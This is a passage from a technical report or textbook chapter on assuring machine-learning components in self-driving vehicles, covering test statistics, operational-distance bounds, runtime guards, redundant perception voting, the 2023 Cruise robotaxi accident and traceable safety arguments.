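| Over 20 m | 800 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Detector A's misses lead to 1 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.001 = 0.104 expected collisions, and detector B's to 0.401. B is almost four times as dangerous, although both have a recall of 99.5%. Their misses can differ in more than distance. For example, one detector might miss people walking away from the road while the other misses people stepping onto it.

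A developer can judge how far test results support a system-level claim by using them to calculate a quantity that appears in the claim. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, do this for an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers by those estimates. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. They model how the true position changes over time, given the earlier position and the network's estimates, and calculate the probability that the claim holds at each moment. An estimation error lowers this probability noticeably if it pushes the aircraft sideways for several seconds, but hardly at all if the controller corrects it straight away.

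Such a model needs its own checks. Asaadi and colleagues divide the aircraft's position into nine ranges, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. If the inputs are unlike any of the data used to build the model, it assigns the same probability to every range. This is meant to express ignorance, but it gives a probability of 7/9, or 78%, that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. On a runway 30 metres wide, an aircraft placed at random would be that close only 13% of the time. A reviewer can find this kind of fault by giving the model meaningless inputs and checking the confidence it returns.

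### What an average over conditions hides

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained an object detector on BDD100K, a large public collection of street images, and sorted its results by weather and time of day. These are some of their figures for people:

| Conditions | People | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
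| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

Leaving out the 22 people in fog would change the overall recall by less than 0.05 percentage points, so nobody could detect the problem from the total. The sample is also too small to measure recall in fog well. If each person counts as an independent trial, that recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, and the range is wider if several of the 22 were in the same image. The developer therefore has to exclude fog at dawn and dusk from the operating domain for now, or collect many more images of it.

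Sorting results by condition only works if the sorting is accurate. Suppose 1% of the clear daytime cases (42 people, of whom the detector found 27) are mislabeled as fog. Measured recall in the fog group rises from 23% to 50%, while its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, because the formula used by Herd and colleagues gives a lower uncertainty as cases are added, even mislabeled ones. They conclude that such mistakes mainly make the conditions look more alike and do not create false confidence, but their formula suggests that they can in a small group.

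To find weaknesses, testers deliberately collect difficult cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, expect good additional test data to lower the measured performance at first, as it did in both of their case studies, which concerned stop signs and railway tracks. But a test set built in this way no longer represents operation. Suppose difficult cases make up 2% of operation, and a person detector misses 5% of them and 0.1% of the easy ones. It then misses about 0.2% of people in service, but 2.6% on a test set in which half the cases are difficult. Only the first figure is a failure rate that the safety case can use. The developer can calculate it from the test results by weighting each group's miss rate by the group's share of operation, provided that someone has measured that share.

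### Discounting a recall figure for doubts

A developer can rarely show that the labels and the sample are perfect, so it would be useful to know how much a small doubt about them matters. Herd and Burton calculate this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. For a test with r passes and s failures,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

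where the 2 represents the lack of evidence before the test. With no results at all, the uncertainty is 1. For the shuttle's 39,800 passes and 200 failures, belief is 0.99495, disbelief 0.00500 and uncertainty 0.00005.

The next step, called trust discounting, multiplies belief and disbelief by the trust in the evidence and adds whatever is left over to the uncertainty. Suppose the developer has a belief of 0.99 that the labels are right and 0.995 that the images represent the route. The product is 0.985. Belief in the detector falls to 0.9801, disbelief to 0.0049, and uncertainty rises to 0.0150. The expected recall is the belief plus half the uncertainty, because the method treats an unsupported claim as equally likely to be true or false:

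0.9801 + 0.0150 ÷ 2 = 0.9876

Two small doubts lower the expected recall from 99.5% to 98.76%, which is still above the 98% target. But the uncertainty is now 0.0150, the same as a test with only about 131 cases would leave. The 95% interval is much wider and its lower end is about 96.3%, so the detector no longer meets its target with that confidence.

More testing would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of images. With 400,000 cases and the same pass rate, the expected recall would still be 98.76%. If the developer has a second team check the labels, compares the images with recordings from the route, and can then justify a belief of 0.999 in each, the lower end rises to 98.8% and the detector meets its target without more test images.

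Reporting results to four decimal places makes the method look more objective than it is. Somebody has to choose the 0.99, and counting half of the uncertainty in the detector's favour is a convention. A reviewer who counts all of it against the detector gets an expected recall of 98.0%. In Herd and Burton's example, the result depends heavily on how much of the operating domain the data covered, which is the hardest input to measure. Their network found 470 of 480 roadworks signs, a recall of 98%. The small sample alone lowered the cautious estimate to 95.6%, and imperfect calibration (the match between the network's stated confidence and its actual results) lowered it to 94%. They then tried different assumptions about coverage. The lower limit was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage. They acknowledge that empirical work still has to show how well these ranges capture the real statistical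 uncertainty. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which source of uncertainty lowers the estimate most than for deciding a close case.

### Same test score, different behaviour

Test results apply to one trained model. If the team retrains it on the same data with different random starting values, the new model may score just as well and still behave differently on the road. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020, meaning that the data and the test score don't determine which of many possible models the training will produce. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The classifiers did almost equally well on the standard test images, but their results differed much more on images that had been altered, for instance by making them coarser. Models that grade eye disease from photographs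 of the retina showed similar differences when the photographs came from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

Later findings were more encouraging but mixed. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across a wide range of models and changes in conditions, models with better ordinary test scores mostly also did better in the new conditions. Teney and colleagues then found real data sets on which models with better ordinary scores did worse in the new conditions, and argued that earlier studies could have missed this because they compared too narrow a selection of models. A high score is therefore usually a good sign, but developers can't rely on small differences in score to choose between models.

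A retrained model needs new evidence in the assurance case even if its total score has improved. Suppose the shuttle's new detector finds 60 of the 200 people that the old one missed, but misses 40 that the old one found. Recall rises from 99.50% to 99.55%. If most of those 40 people use wheelchairs, the shuttle has become more dangerous for wheelchair users. The developer should compare the versions case by case and check what the new failures have in common. Training several versions and testing each one in fog, in glare and with a different camera also shows how much of a good result is due to chance. If their recall in fog ranges from 40% to 85%, the training process doesn't control that behaviour, and test results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

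### How far a system must drive without a failure

One way to avoid most of the premises about metrics and labels is to test the whole system in real operation and count collisions. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the probability of having none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the distance for 95% confidence:

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

If the limit is one collision in 3.85 million km, the vehicle has to drive 3.00 × 3.85 million, or about 11.5 million km, without a collision. For the lane-keeping car that Shahbeigi and colleagues analyse, the limit is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which requires 300 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to complete them. A large operator could manage the first test, but nobody can complete the second before the car goes on sale.

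The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failure in that distance would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe enough, which also depends on what the developer knew beforehand. Allowing for one collision raises the required distance to 4.74 ÷ λ, or 18.3 million km. The calculation assumes that neither the software nor the traffic changes during testing, so a developer who releases a new version every month has to argue that the kilometres driven by older versions still count.

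Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that failure-free operation is weak evidence of long-run reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees n hours without a failure, should expect even odds of a failure in the next n hours. A test of a few thousand hours can therefore support confidence in the next few thousand hours, but not in the life of a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good engineering practice or a model of the system's structure, helps, but not enough to validate the most demanding targets for complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability this way.

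In conventional software, the engineers' understanding of the program fills much of the gap between the test results and the system-level claim, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding currently out of reach for learned components. The developer therefore has to find other evidence, unless redundancy allows a less demanding target for the component.

### Four substitutes for driving

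Four methods reduce the amount of driving, and each one puts an assumption in its place.

| Method | What it uses | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Confidence from before the test | That confidence is justified, and by separate evidence |
| Operational-profile models | Failure rates for small parts of the input space | The developer knows how often each part occurs |
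| Extreme value theory | Near misses | Collisions are more extreme versions of the same events |
| Simulation | Simulated driving | The simulator reproduces what makes the real system fail |

**Conservative Bayesian inference.** Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which gives the probability of each failure rate before the test. Nobody can justify a complete prior for a new vehicle, so the conservative version needs only part of one, for example that the developer is 90% sure the rate is at most a hundredth of the limit. Of all the priors that fit this statement, it uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

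For a test without failures, the least favourable prior is easy to find. Let θ be the developer's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and p the limit. The worst case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. After n kilometres without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

θ·e^(−εn) ÷ (θ·e^(−εn) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pn))

With ε at a hundredth of the limit, reaching 95% requires these distances:

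| Confidence before the test | Failure-free distance for one collision in 3.85 million km |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 million km |
| 80% | 6.1 million km |
| 90% | 2.9 million km |
| 94% | 0.8 million km |
| 95% | None |

The same formula applies to the rate of fatal accidents among American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. With 90% prior confidence, it gives 69 million miles of testing instead of the 275 million that the think tank RAND calculated without a prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares the same two figures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also points out that relatively high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount.

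The last row of the table shows that a developer who is already 95% sure needs no testing. For a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a developer who is 90% sure still needs about 75 million hours of it. A reviewer should therefore examine the source of the developer's initial confidence more closely than the driving record. If that confidence comes from earlier driving, counting the same driving again as test results uses the same evidence twice.

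A collision during the test sharply increases the driving the method requires, because it is strong evidence against the claim that the rate is a hundredth of the limit. With 90% confidence beforehand, one collision raises the required distance from 2.9 million km to at least 20.8 million, more than the 18.3 million under the ordinary calculation. The 2019 paper on road testing likewise calculates that more miles are needed than RAND does when it assumes 43 fatalities during the test, and defends this as in the interest of public safety.

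**Operational-profile models.** An operational profile states how often each kind of input occurs in service. In their 2022 reliability model for learned classifiers, Yi Dong and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how often an input falls into each cell and how likely the classifier is to fail there, multiply the two, and add up the results. This is the same weighting as for the easy and difficult cases, but the cells are small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. A tester can therefore look for failures around each known input instead of testing that input alone.

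The method makes good use of limited test data when the inputs are a few measurements. For camera images, there are far too many cells to work through, so the developer has to compress the images first and assume that the compression preserves whatever causes failures. The profile may be an even weaker point. If the developer estimates that fog at dawn occurs on 0.1% of trips and it really occurs on 1%, that cell's calculated contribution to the failure rate is ten times too small, however carefully the tester examined the cell. Comparing the assumed profile with the operating logs, preferably for each season, reveals such errors.

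**Extreme value theory.** Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record, can extrapolate from near misses to collisions, which are much rarer. A common measure of how close an encounter came to a collision is the time to collision, meaning the time left until impact if both parties kept their speed and direction. This invented record of 100,000 km counts each encounter once, at its most dangerous moment.

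| Time to collision | Encounters observed | Expected if each step is 10 times rarer | Expected if the last three steps are only 5 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.0 s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under 0.8 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Under 0.6 s | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Under 0.4 s | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 0.2 s | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 s (collision) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The first extrapolation predicts one collision in 10 million km, well within the limit of one in 3.85 million. The second predicts one in 1.25 million km, about three times the limit. The test record can't show which is right, because for the distance driven so far they differ only in whether they predict one or two encounters under 0.4 seconds. Extrapolating saves the developer a great deal of driving, but the developer should always report the range of plausible extrapolations with the result.

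The choice of measure also matters, as Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found in 2017 when they applied the theory to recordings from cars. Learned components raise a more basic problem. Extrapolation works if a collision is like a near miss except that the vehicle braked a little later. But if the detector never reports a person, the vehicle doesn't brake at all, and no series of increasingly close near misses precedes the collision. The method therefore suits late or weak reactions better than missed detections. Someone should check whether the worst near misses had the same causes as the mild ones.

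**Simulation.** A thousand computers that each simulate driving at ten times real speed could complete 300 million hours in about three and a half years. They can also repeat situations too dangerous to stage on a road. More simulated hours reduce statistical uncertainty but do not correct errors in the simulator. For example, if the simulator omits a condition that occurs once in 10 million hours of real driving and always makes the lane-keeping car leave its lane, the real failure rate is at least 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is ten times the limit, even if the simulation runs for 300 million hours without a failure.

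The evidence also covers only what the team chose to simulate. Asaadi and colleagues used a commercial flight simulator with clear and overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. Their probabilities may be accurate for those conditions, but they are not evidence about taxiing at night or in rain. A simulated pedestrian can also look convincing to an engineer but differ from a real one in textures or sensor noise that a learned component responds to. The component may then perform better or worse in simulation than on the road, and the developer cannot tell which without real data.

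Developers can measure how well simulator results transfer by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track. The usual summary is the share of scenarios with the same outcome, which is misleading because most scenarios pass in both. Suppose that of 200 scenarios, 190 pass in both settings, 4 fail in both, 5 fail only on the track and 1 fails only in the simulator. The outcomes agree in 97% of scenarios, but the simulator reproduces only 4 of the 9 track failures. It produces 5 failures in total, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the failure rate by almost half. The five track failures it missed are the most useful result, because they show what the simulator leaves out, such as spray from other cars or reflections on a wet road.

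Simulation results are stronger evidence against the claim than for it. One simulated collision that the team can reproduce on the track shows that the design has a fault, even if the simulator is wrong in other ways. Simulated kilometres support the claim only if there is evidence that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter, and the developer has to renew that evidence whenever the network, the camera or the simulator changes.

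## Designing the system so that less depends on the learned component

Nobody can drive 300 million failure-free hours before a car goes on sale, but the developer can change the design so that the learned component needs less evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this in the 2025 revision of their report and call it the dependability perspective. Developers who follow it trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler parts that can be assured by conventional means, because neither testing nor engineers' understanding of learned components can justify very low failure rates. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin similarly. Under the opposite approach, the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance in the learned component itself through careful training, tuning and examination. Real projects fall between the two,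 so a reviewer should find out how much of the argument depends on the component's quality.

### Requirements that a guard can enforce

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an assumption or a limit still holds. A guard is a runtime monitor that can also override the component it checks. A guard's requirement can be much simpler than the component's. For example, one sentence and a map are enough to specify "never leave this airspace", but nobody can write a complete requirement for "fly a good inspection route".

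Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside such a boundary. A learned component flies it, a conventional navigation system measures its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it gets too close to the boundary. Suppose the aircraft flies at 20 m/s over a field one kilometre square. If the guidance system needs one second to take over and then slows the aircraft at 4 m/s², the aircraft travels 20 + 50 = 70 metres before it stops. Because the measured position may be off by 5 metres, the guidance system has to intervene 75 metres before the boundary. The learned component can then fly freely within a square 850 metres on each side, or 72% of the field.

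With the guard in place, the claim that the aircraft stays inside the boundary depends on a position error, a response time and a deceleration, all of which engineers can measure. The developer must also show that the learned component cannot disable or delay the guard, for instance by overloading a computer they share. The guard enforces only the boundary, so it does not stop the aircraft from inspecting the wrong field within the boundary.

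A guard could also enforce the limit on changes to vasopressor doses from the sepsis example, by withholding any larger change until a doctor confirms it. The guard would need a correct record of the current dose, but not a definition of good treatment.

Sometimes a developer can change the whole concept of the system to make a simple guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an autonomous shuttle with its own isolated track wouldn't need sophisticated perception. This option isn't available if the shuttle is meant to run on ordinary streets.

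### Guards that depend on perception

On a street, a guard needs the locations of nearby people. Conventional software can check a planned path against a list of nearby objects, for example with the RSS formula for safe distances. But if that list comes from the same learned detector that the planner uses, the guard will accept a path through any pedestrian the detector missed. The assurance argument then still depends on the vague concept "pedestrian", because the guard's input depends on it.

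Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures, including these four:

| Architecture | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planning without a guard | No assurance |
| A conventional guard that checks planned actions against the learned component's list of objects | Engineers can verify the calculation but not the list, so the system remains without assurance |
| A separate backup guard with conventional sensing and software | Assurance for the hazards it covers, but its interventions may be crude |
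| Both kinds of guard and two different learned perception systems | Assurance from the backup guard, which should have to intervene less often |

The ranking is based on reasoning about what each part depends on, not on measured failure rates. Its main point is sound, because a check can't correct an error in its own input.

A backup guard can work without recognizing pedestrians if it brakes for any solid object in the vehicle's path. But it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking gave some protection when a car was about to run into the one ahead, but none when two cars met side-on at a junction. A backup guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system would correctly drive over.

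Such false alarms can also cause accidents. In this invented comparison, the main system fails to brake for a real danger ten times in a million kilometres, and one unnecessary emergency stop in 5,000 causes a rear-end collision.

| Guard | Real dangers it catches | Unnecessary stops per million km | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Strict | 99% | 10,000 | 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 |
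| Lenient | 90% | 200 | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 |

The car has half as many collisions with the lenient guard as with the strict one, even though the lenient guard misses ten times as many dangers. The strict guard would also throw passengers forward every 100 kilometres, and people would soon want to switch it off. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off before the Tempe crash, when they made the software wait a second before reacting to an emergency.

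Nuclear power stations reduce this conflict with three layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a highly assured shutdown system intervenes if both fail. In a car, a middle layer could treat the cardboard box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so that the backup guard does not have to brake. This middle layer can use learned perception because, if it fails, the result is a harsh stop rather than a collision, as long as the backup guard covers the hazard.

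### Three channels and a vote

When every adequate guard needs learned perception, the developer can use several perception channels and let them vote. If each of three channels misses a pedestrian with probability p, and the car brakes when at least two report one, the system fails when two or three channels miss. For independent failures the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ for p = 10⁻³. Two-out-of-three voting also prevents a false alarm in a single channel from stopping the car.

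The result changes greatly if some failures affect all channels at once. The shares below are illustrative.

| Share of each channel's failures common to all three | Failure probability after voting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

At 5%, the common failures contribute 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and everything else adds about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so improving the individual channels helps much less than finding out what they have in common.

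BMW used redundancy of this kind to make the approval of a real product manageable. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They warn that they simplified their examples, especially the numbers. In one, engineers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, and three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The engineers estimate each sensor's failure probability as

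(misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

so that a sensor without misses doesn't count as perfect. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and voting reduces the failure probability to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The reduction in testing grows as the target becomes stricter. In another of their examples, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and a collision with it is fatal in one case in ten. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail in at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. Showing this by testing the complete car would take about two million trials without a failure. Three equally good, independent channels would each need a failure probability of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 2,450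 trials to show, or about 800 times fewer.

Both savings depend on the channels failing independently, which the smaller test can't establish. If 5% of each channel's failures were common to all three, the system would fail in about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, 40 times the target, but 2,450 trials would still have a 95% chance of showing no common failure. Showing by testing that common failures are rare enough would again require the two million trials. Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude that nobody can feasibly validate independence at this level, though developers can gain modest confidence in it and look for signs that it is absent. They add that some situations are hard to interpret, so different channels may fail in them together.

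In their example, Werling and colleagues use sensors with different physical principles and train the channels on separate data. They also model known common causes of failure rather than relying on independence alone. For instance, radar and lidar algorithms can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, so engineers should estimate their performance for stationary objects separately.

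A vote between channels can fail when the same condition affects several of them, as happened when dirty signs caused the vote over 12 images to fail in the taxiing example. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy spray, where each channel misses 5% of pedestrians, and each channel's average failure probability is still 10⁻³. Even if the channels fail independently within each condition, the voted system fails in about 7 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, 24 times the rate calculated from the average alone. A model that separates spray from dry weather gives the correct rate, but only if somebody has identified spray as a common cause.

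Engineers can search for such causes with designed experiments. Werling and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data from a known formula for detection distance. In their example, 100 tests that changed one factor at a time missed the effect of another vehicle's angle, because the angle made no difference at low speed. Another 96 tests, covering every combination of high and low values, detected the effect. The search covers only the factors that someone has listed, and they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate dependence from rare failures. Their figures should also be recalculated before reuse, because a later example prints the three sensors' failure probabilities ten times too low, which would make the voted result a hundred times too low.

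The method also shows where a conventional rule could remove the need for better perception. In the blocked-lane example, a simulation gave 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the rate for human drivers across all scenarios. The car's speed affected this result the most. Fleet data showed that vehicles stuck out into the lane because the neighbouring lane was congested, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic beside it. They could write that requirement exactly, and it reduced the risk without a better detector.

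### Leaving the operational design domain

All these figures apply only inside the ODD, so the vehicle also needs monitors that detect when it is about to leave it. In BMW's simplified product definition, the car prompts the driver to take over in rain, before roadworks, before an exit and when the jam clears. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car stops in its lane.

A monitor needs to give enough warning for the manoeuvre it triggers. The small-town shuttle may not operate in fog with visibility under 100 metres. If it needs 60 seconds to reach a safe stopping place, and visibility can fall by 2 metres a second as it drives into a fog bank, the monitor has to react when visibility drops to 220 metres. On a morning when visibility settles at 150 metres, the shuttle will stop even though it never left its permitted conditions. The developer can avoid some of these stops by letting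 the shuttle slow down first.

Monitors can also select the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the domain into micro-ODDs, each with its own backup guard. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a highway might need longer-range cameras and a guard that adjusts the speed. They think recognising the current micro-ODD may be simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that deserves some trust. But a recognition error would activate the wrong guard, so the assurance case needs strong evidence that the detector is reliable.

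No monitor can directly check the rule "stop in any condition we didn't list", because no sensor detects unlisted conditions. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is a partial substitute, but SMIRK's safety case showed how unreliable one can be. Developers should therefore state in the argument which limits the vehicle checks, which a person checks, and which nobody checks.

### The Cruise accident of 2023

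When a monitor or guard intervenes, the vehicle must reach a safe state. The industry calls this a minimal risk condition, which SAE J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk in this condition doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name.

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Koopman reconstructs what followed from reports Cruise commissioned.

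| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
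| 5.8 | The wheel slip makes the software slow the taxi down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The designers wanted a taxi to move out of traffic after certain collisions, and the software did this. In a recall document filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise describes the defect as pulling over when the car should stay where it is. The taxi also had no need to pull over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept it from detecting this. The investigators found no hardware or software failure.

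The requirement to "reach a minimal risk condition" is as vague as "drive safely", because the safest state depends on what has just happened. It had been refined into a rule that a car should pull over after a side impact. The rule assumed that the software classifies collisions correctly and that nobody is under the car. Both assumptions were false in the San Francisco collision, and both depended on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

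Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved. They connected within five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. A better requirement might be "After any collision, the vehicle shall remain stationary until a person has confirmed that nobody is under it or in its way." This doesn't depend on the type of impact. It still needs exceptions, such as for a car on a railway crossing, and a stationary car can block an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of San Francisco's emergency services. A fallback manoeuvre therefore needs its own hazard analysis.

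Simple checks limited the harm. The software last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and it braked because something was in the road ahead. The wheel-slip check then ended a manoeuvre that could have dragged her up to 100 feet. Neither check had to recognise a person, but both took effect too late to prevent her injuries. By the investigators' figures, as Koopman reports them, the taxi would have avoided contact if it had braked the moment she entered the lane, although Cruise wrote that it "unavoidably struck her".

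### End-to-end driving models

Guards matter even more when the main system has no internal interfaces. Most of the systems described so far have a separate detector, tracker and planner, so engineers can limit how many frames in a row the detector may miss. An end-to-end model is a single learned system that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. It doesn't have to pass labels between components, so it can avoid errors like the one at Tempe. But because it has no separate components, engineers can't set a limit on a detector's missed pedestrians or divide a failure budget among the parts.

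Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) propose a different structure for the argument in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. One of them works at Wayve, a company that develops end-to-end driving models. They consider it difficult to rely on standards alone because validated standards for this technology are lacking. Their framework divides the work into requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment. It breaks each phase into steps and examines each step under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Developers record claims, evidence and defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be wrong.

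This gives reviewers trace links through the development process to replace those they can no longer have through the software. It can reveal, for example, that nobody checked the measuring equipment used in a test. Chen and colleagues aim for completeness by covering every phase and heading, but that coverage doesn't limit how often the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Someone still has to supply that limit and the evidence for it.

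A developer could restore an interface by training the model to report the objects it detects along with its path. The reports help engineers investigate failures, but the path may not depend on them. If the model reports 99.9% of pedestrians but its path doesn't account for 2% of those it reports, it fails to respond to about 2% of all pedestrians. The developer therefore has to test whether the path responds correctly to pedestrians, as well as whether the model reports them.

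Regulators' texts from 2026 partly avoid the problem. The draft British safety principles describe the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so an examiner can apply them to an end-to-end model as easily as to any other. But the developer then loses the evidence from individual components and has to rely more on test driving, despite its limits.

An independent guard is the more promising solution because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. BMW's design has a comfort channel for normal driving and three simpler sensor channels that brake if the comfort channel doesn't respond sufficiently. The safety argument doesn't depend on the comfort channel, so an end-to-end model could in principle fill that role, though Werling and colleagues don't suggest this. The developer would then set limits on missed objects for the three sensor channels, and would still have to find out what makes them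 fail together.

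## Writing the argument with its gaps visible and keeping it valid in service

Whatever architecture a developer chooses, somebody has to write down why its parts together keep people safe. Trace links alone don't explain this. *Advanced Traceability*, a textbook chapter by the requirements engineer Jeremy Dick and his co-authors, describes a consultant's visit to a defence contractor just before a traceability audit. The requirements lay along one side of the office floor and the code along the other, with pieces of string taped between them. An auditor could see which code was linked to which requirement, but not why that code was sufficient to meet it.

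### A reason on every trace link

The chapter recommends "rich traceability", in which engineers attach a satisfaction argument to each requirement and its links. In one example, a driver must be able to take a military vehicle across soft, wet mud. Engineers refine this into requirements for power to all wheels, 25 cm of ground clearance, three axles and a weight of at most 1.5 tonnes. The satisfaction argument adds the fact that this mud supports 0.5 tonnes per axle. A designer who later wants to remove an axle can see that the vehicle could then weigh at most 1 tonne. Engineers also mark whether they need all the lower-level requirements or any one of them would do.

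The chapter suggests starting each argument with "This requirement will be satisfied by". Here is a poor one for the driverless shuttle:

> The shuttle shall not hit pedestrians. A detector with a recall of at least 98% and brakes that meet the vehicle standard will satisfy this requirement. Both have passed their tests.

Both lower-level claims could be true of a shuttle that regularly hits people, because the missed 2% may all belong to the same few pedestrians and the brakes may need more room than the detector gives them. The argument contains no speed, distance or assumption, so a reviewer has nothing specific to dispute. A better version, with invented figures, looks like this:

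| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | If a person stands in or crosses the shuttle's path at least 30 m ahead, the shuttle stops before it reaches them in all but 2 in a million such approaches. |
| Satisfied by (all needed) | **Speed:** at most 13 m/s on a dry road, 11 m/s on a wet one, and 7 m/s if the air is below 3 °C and rain has fallen in the past 12 hours. |
| | **Detector:** misses the person in at most eight frames, in all but 1 in 10,000 approaches. |
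| | **Guard:** when the detector misses more, a separate lidar guard still stops the shuttle in time in 99 of 100 cases. |
| | **Brakes:** act within 0.5 s of the first report, use all the available grip, and release for at most 0.1 s per missed frame. |
| Provided that | Friction is at least 0.7 on a dry road, 0.4 on a wet one and 0.1 on ice. The road is level. Speed control and brakes together fail in at most 1 in a million approaches. |
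| Why this suffices | Without a miss, the shuttle stops in 18.8 m on a dry road and 20.9 m on a wet one. Eight misses add at most 10.4 m and 8.8 m, so it stops within 30 m. Detector and guard both fail in 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million approaches. Speed control and brakes add 1 in a million. |

Separate requirements must cover people who step out closer than 30 metres or walk towards the shuttle. The guard's figure applies only to approaches in which the detector has failed, so multiplying it by the detector's figure doesn't assume that the two fail independently. Pai writes the learned component's part of such an argument as an assume-guarantee contract, under which the component must reach stated performance figures as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions.

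The better version still contains a mistake, but a reviewer can now find it with a pocket calculator.

### A defeater from statement to repair

A defeater is a stated reason why part of a case might be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as "the shuttle cannot stop in time on ice". An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, such as "the friction values come from another town's roads".

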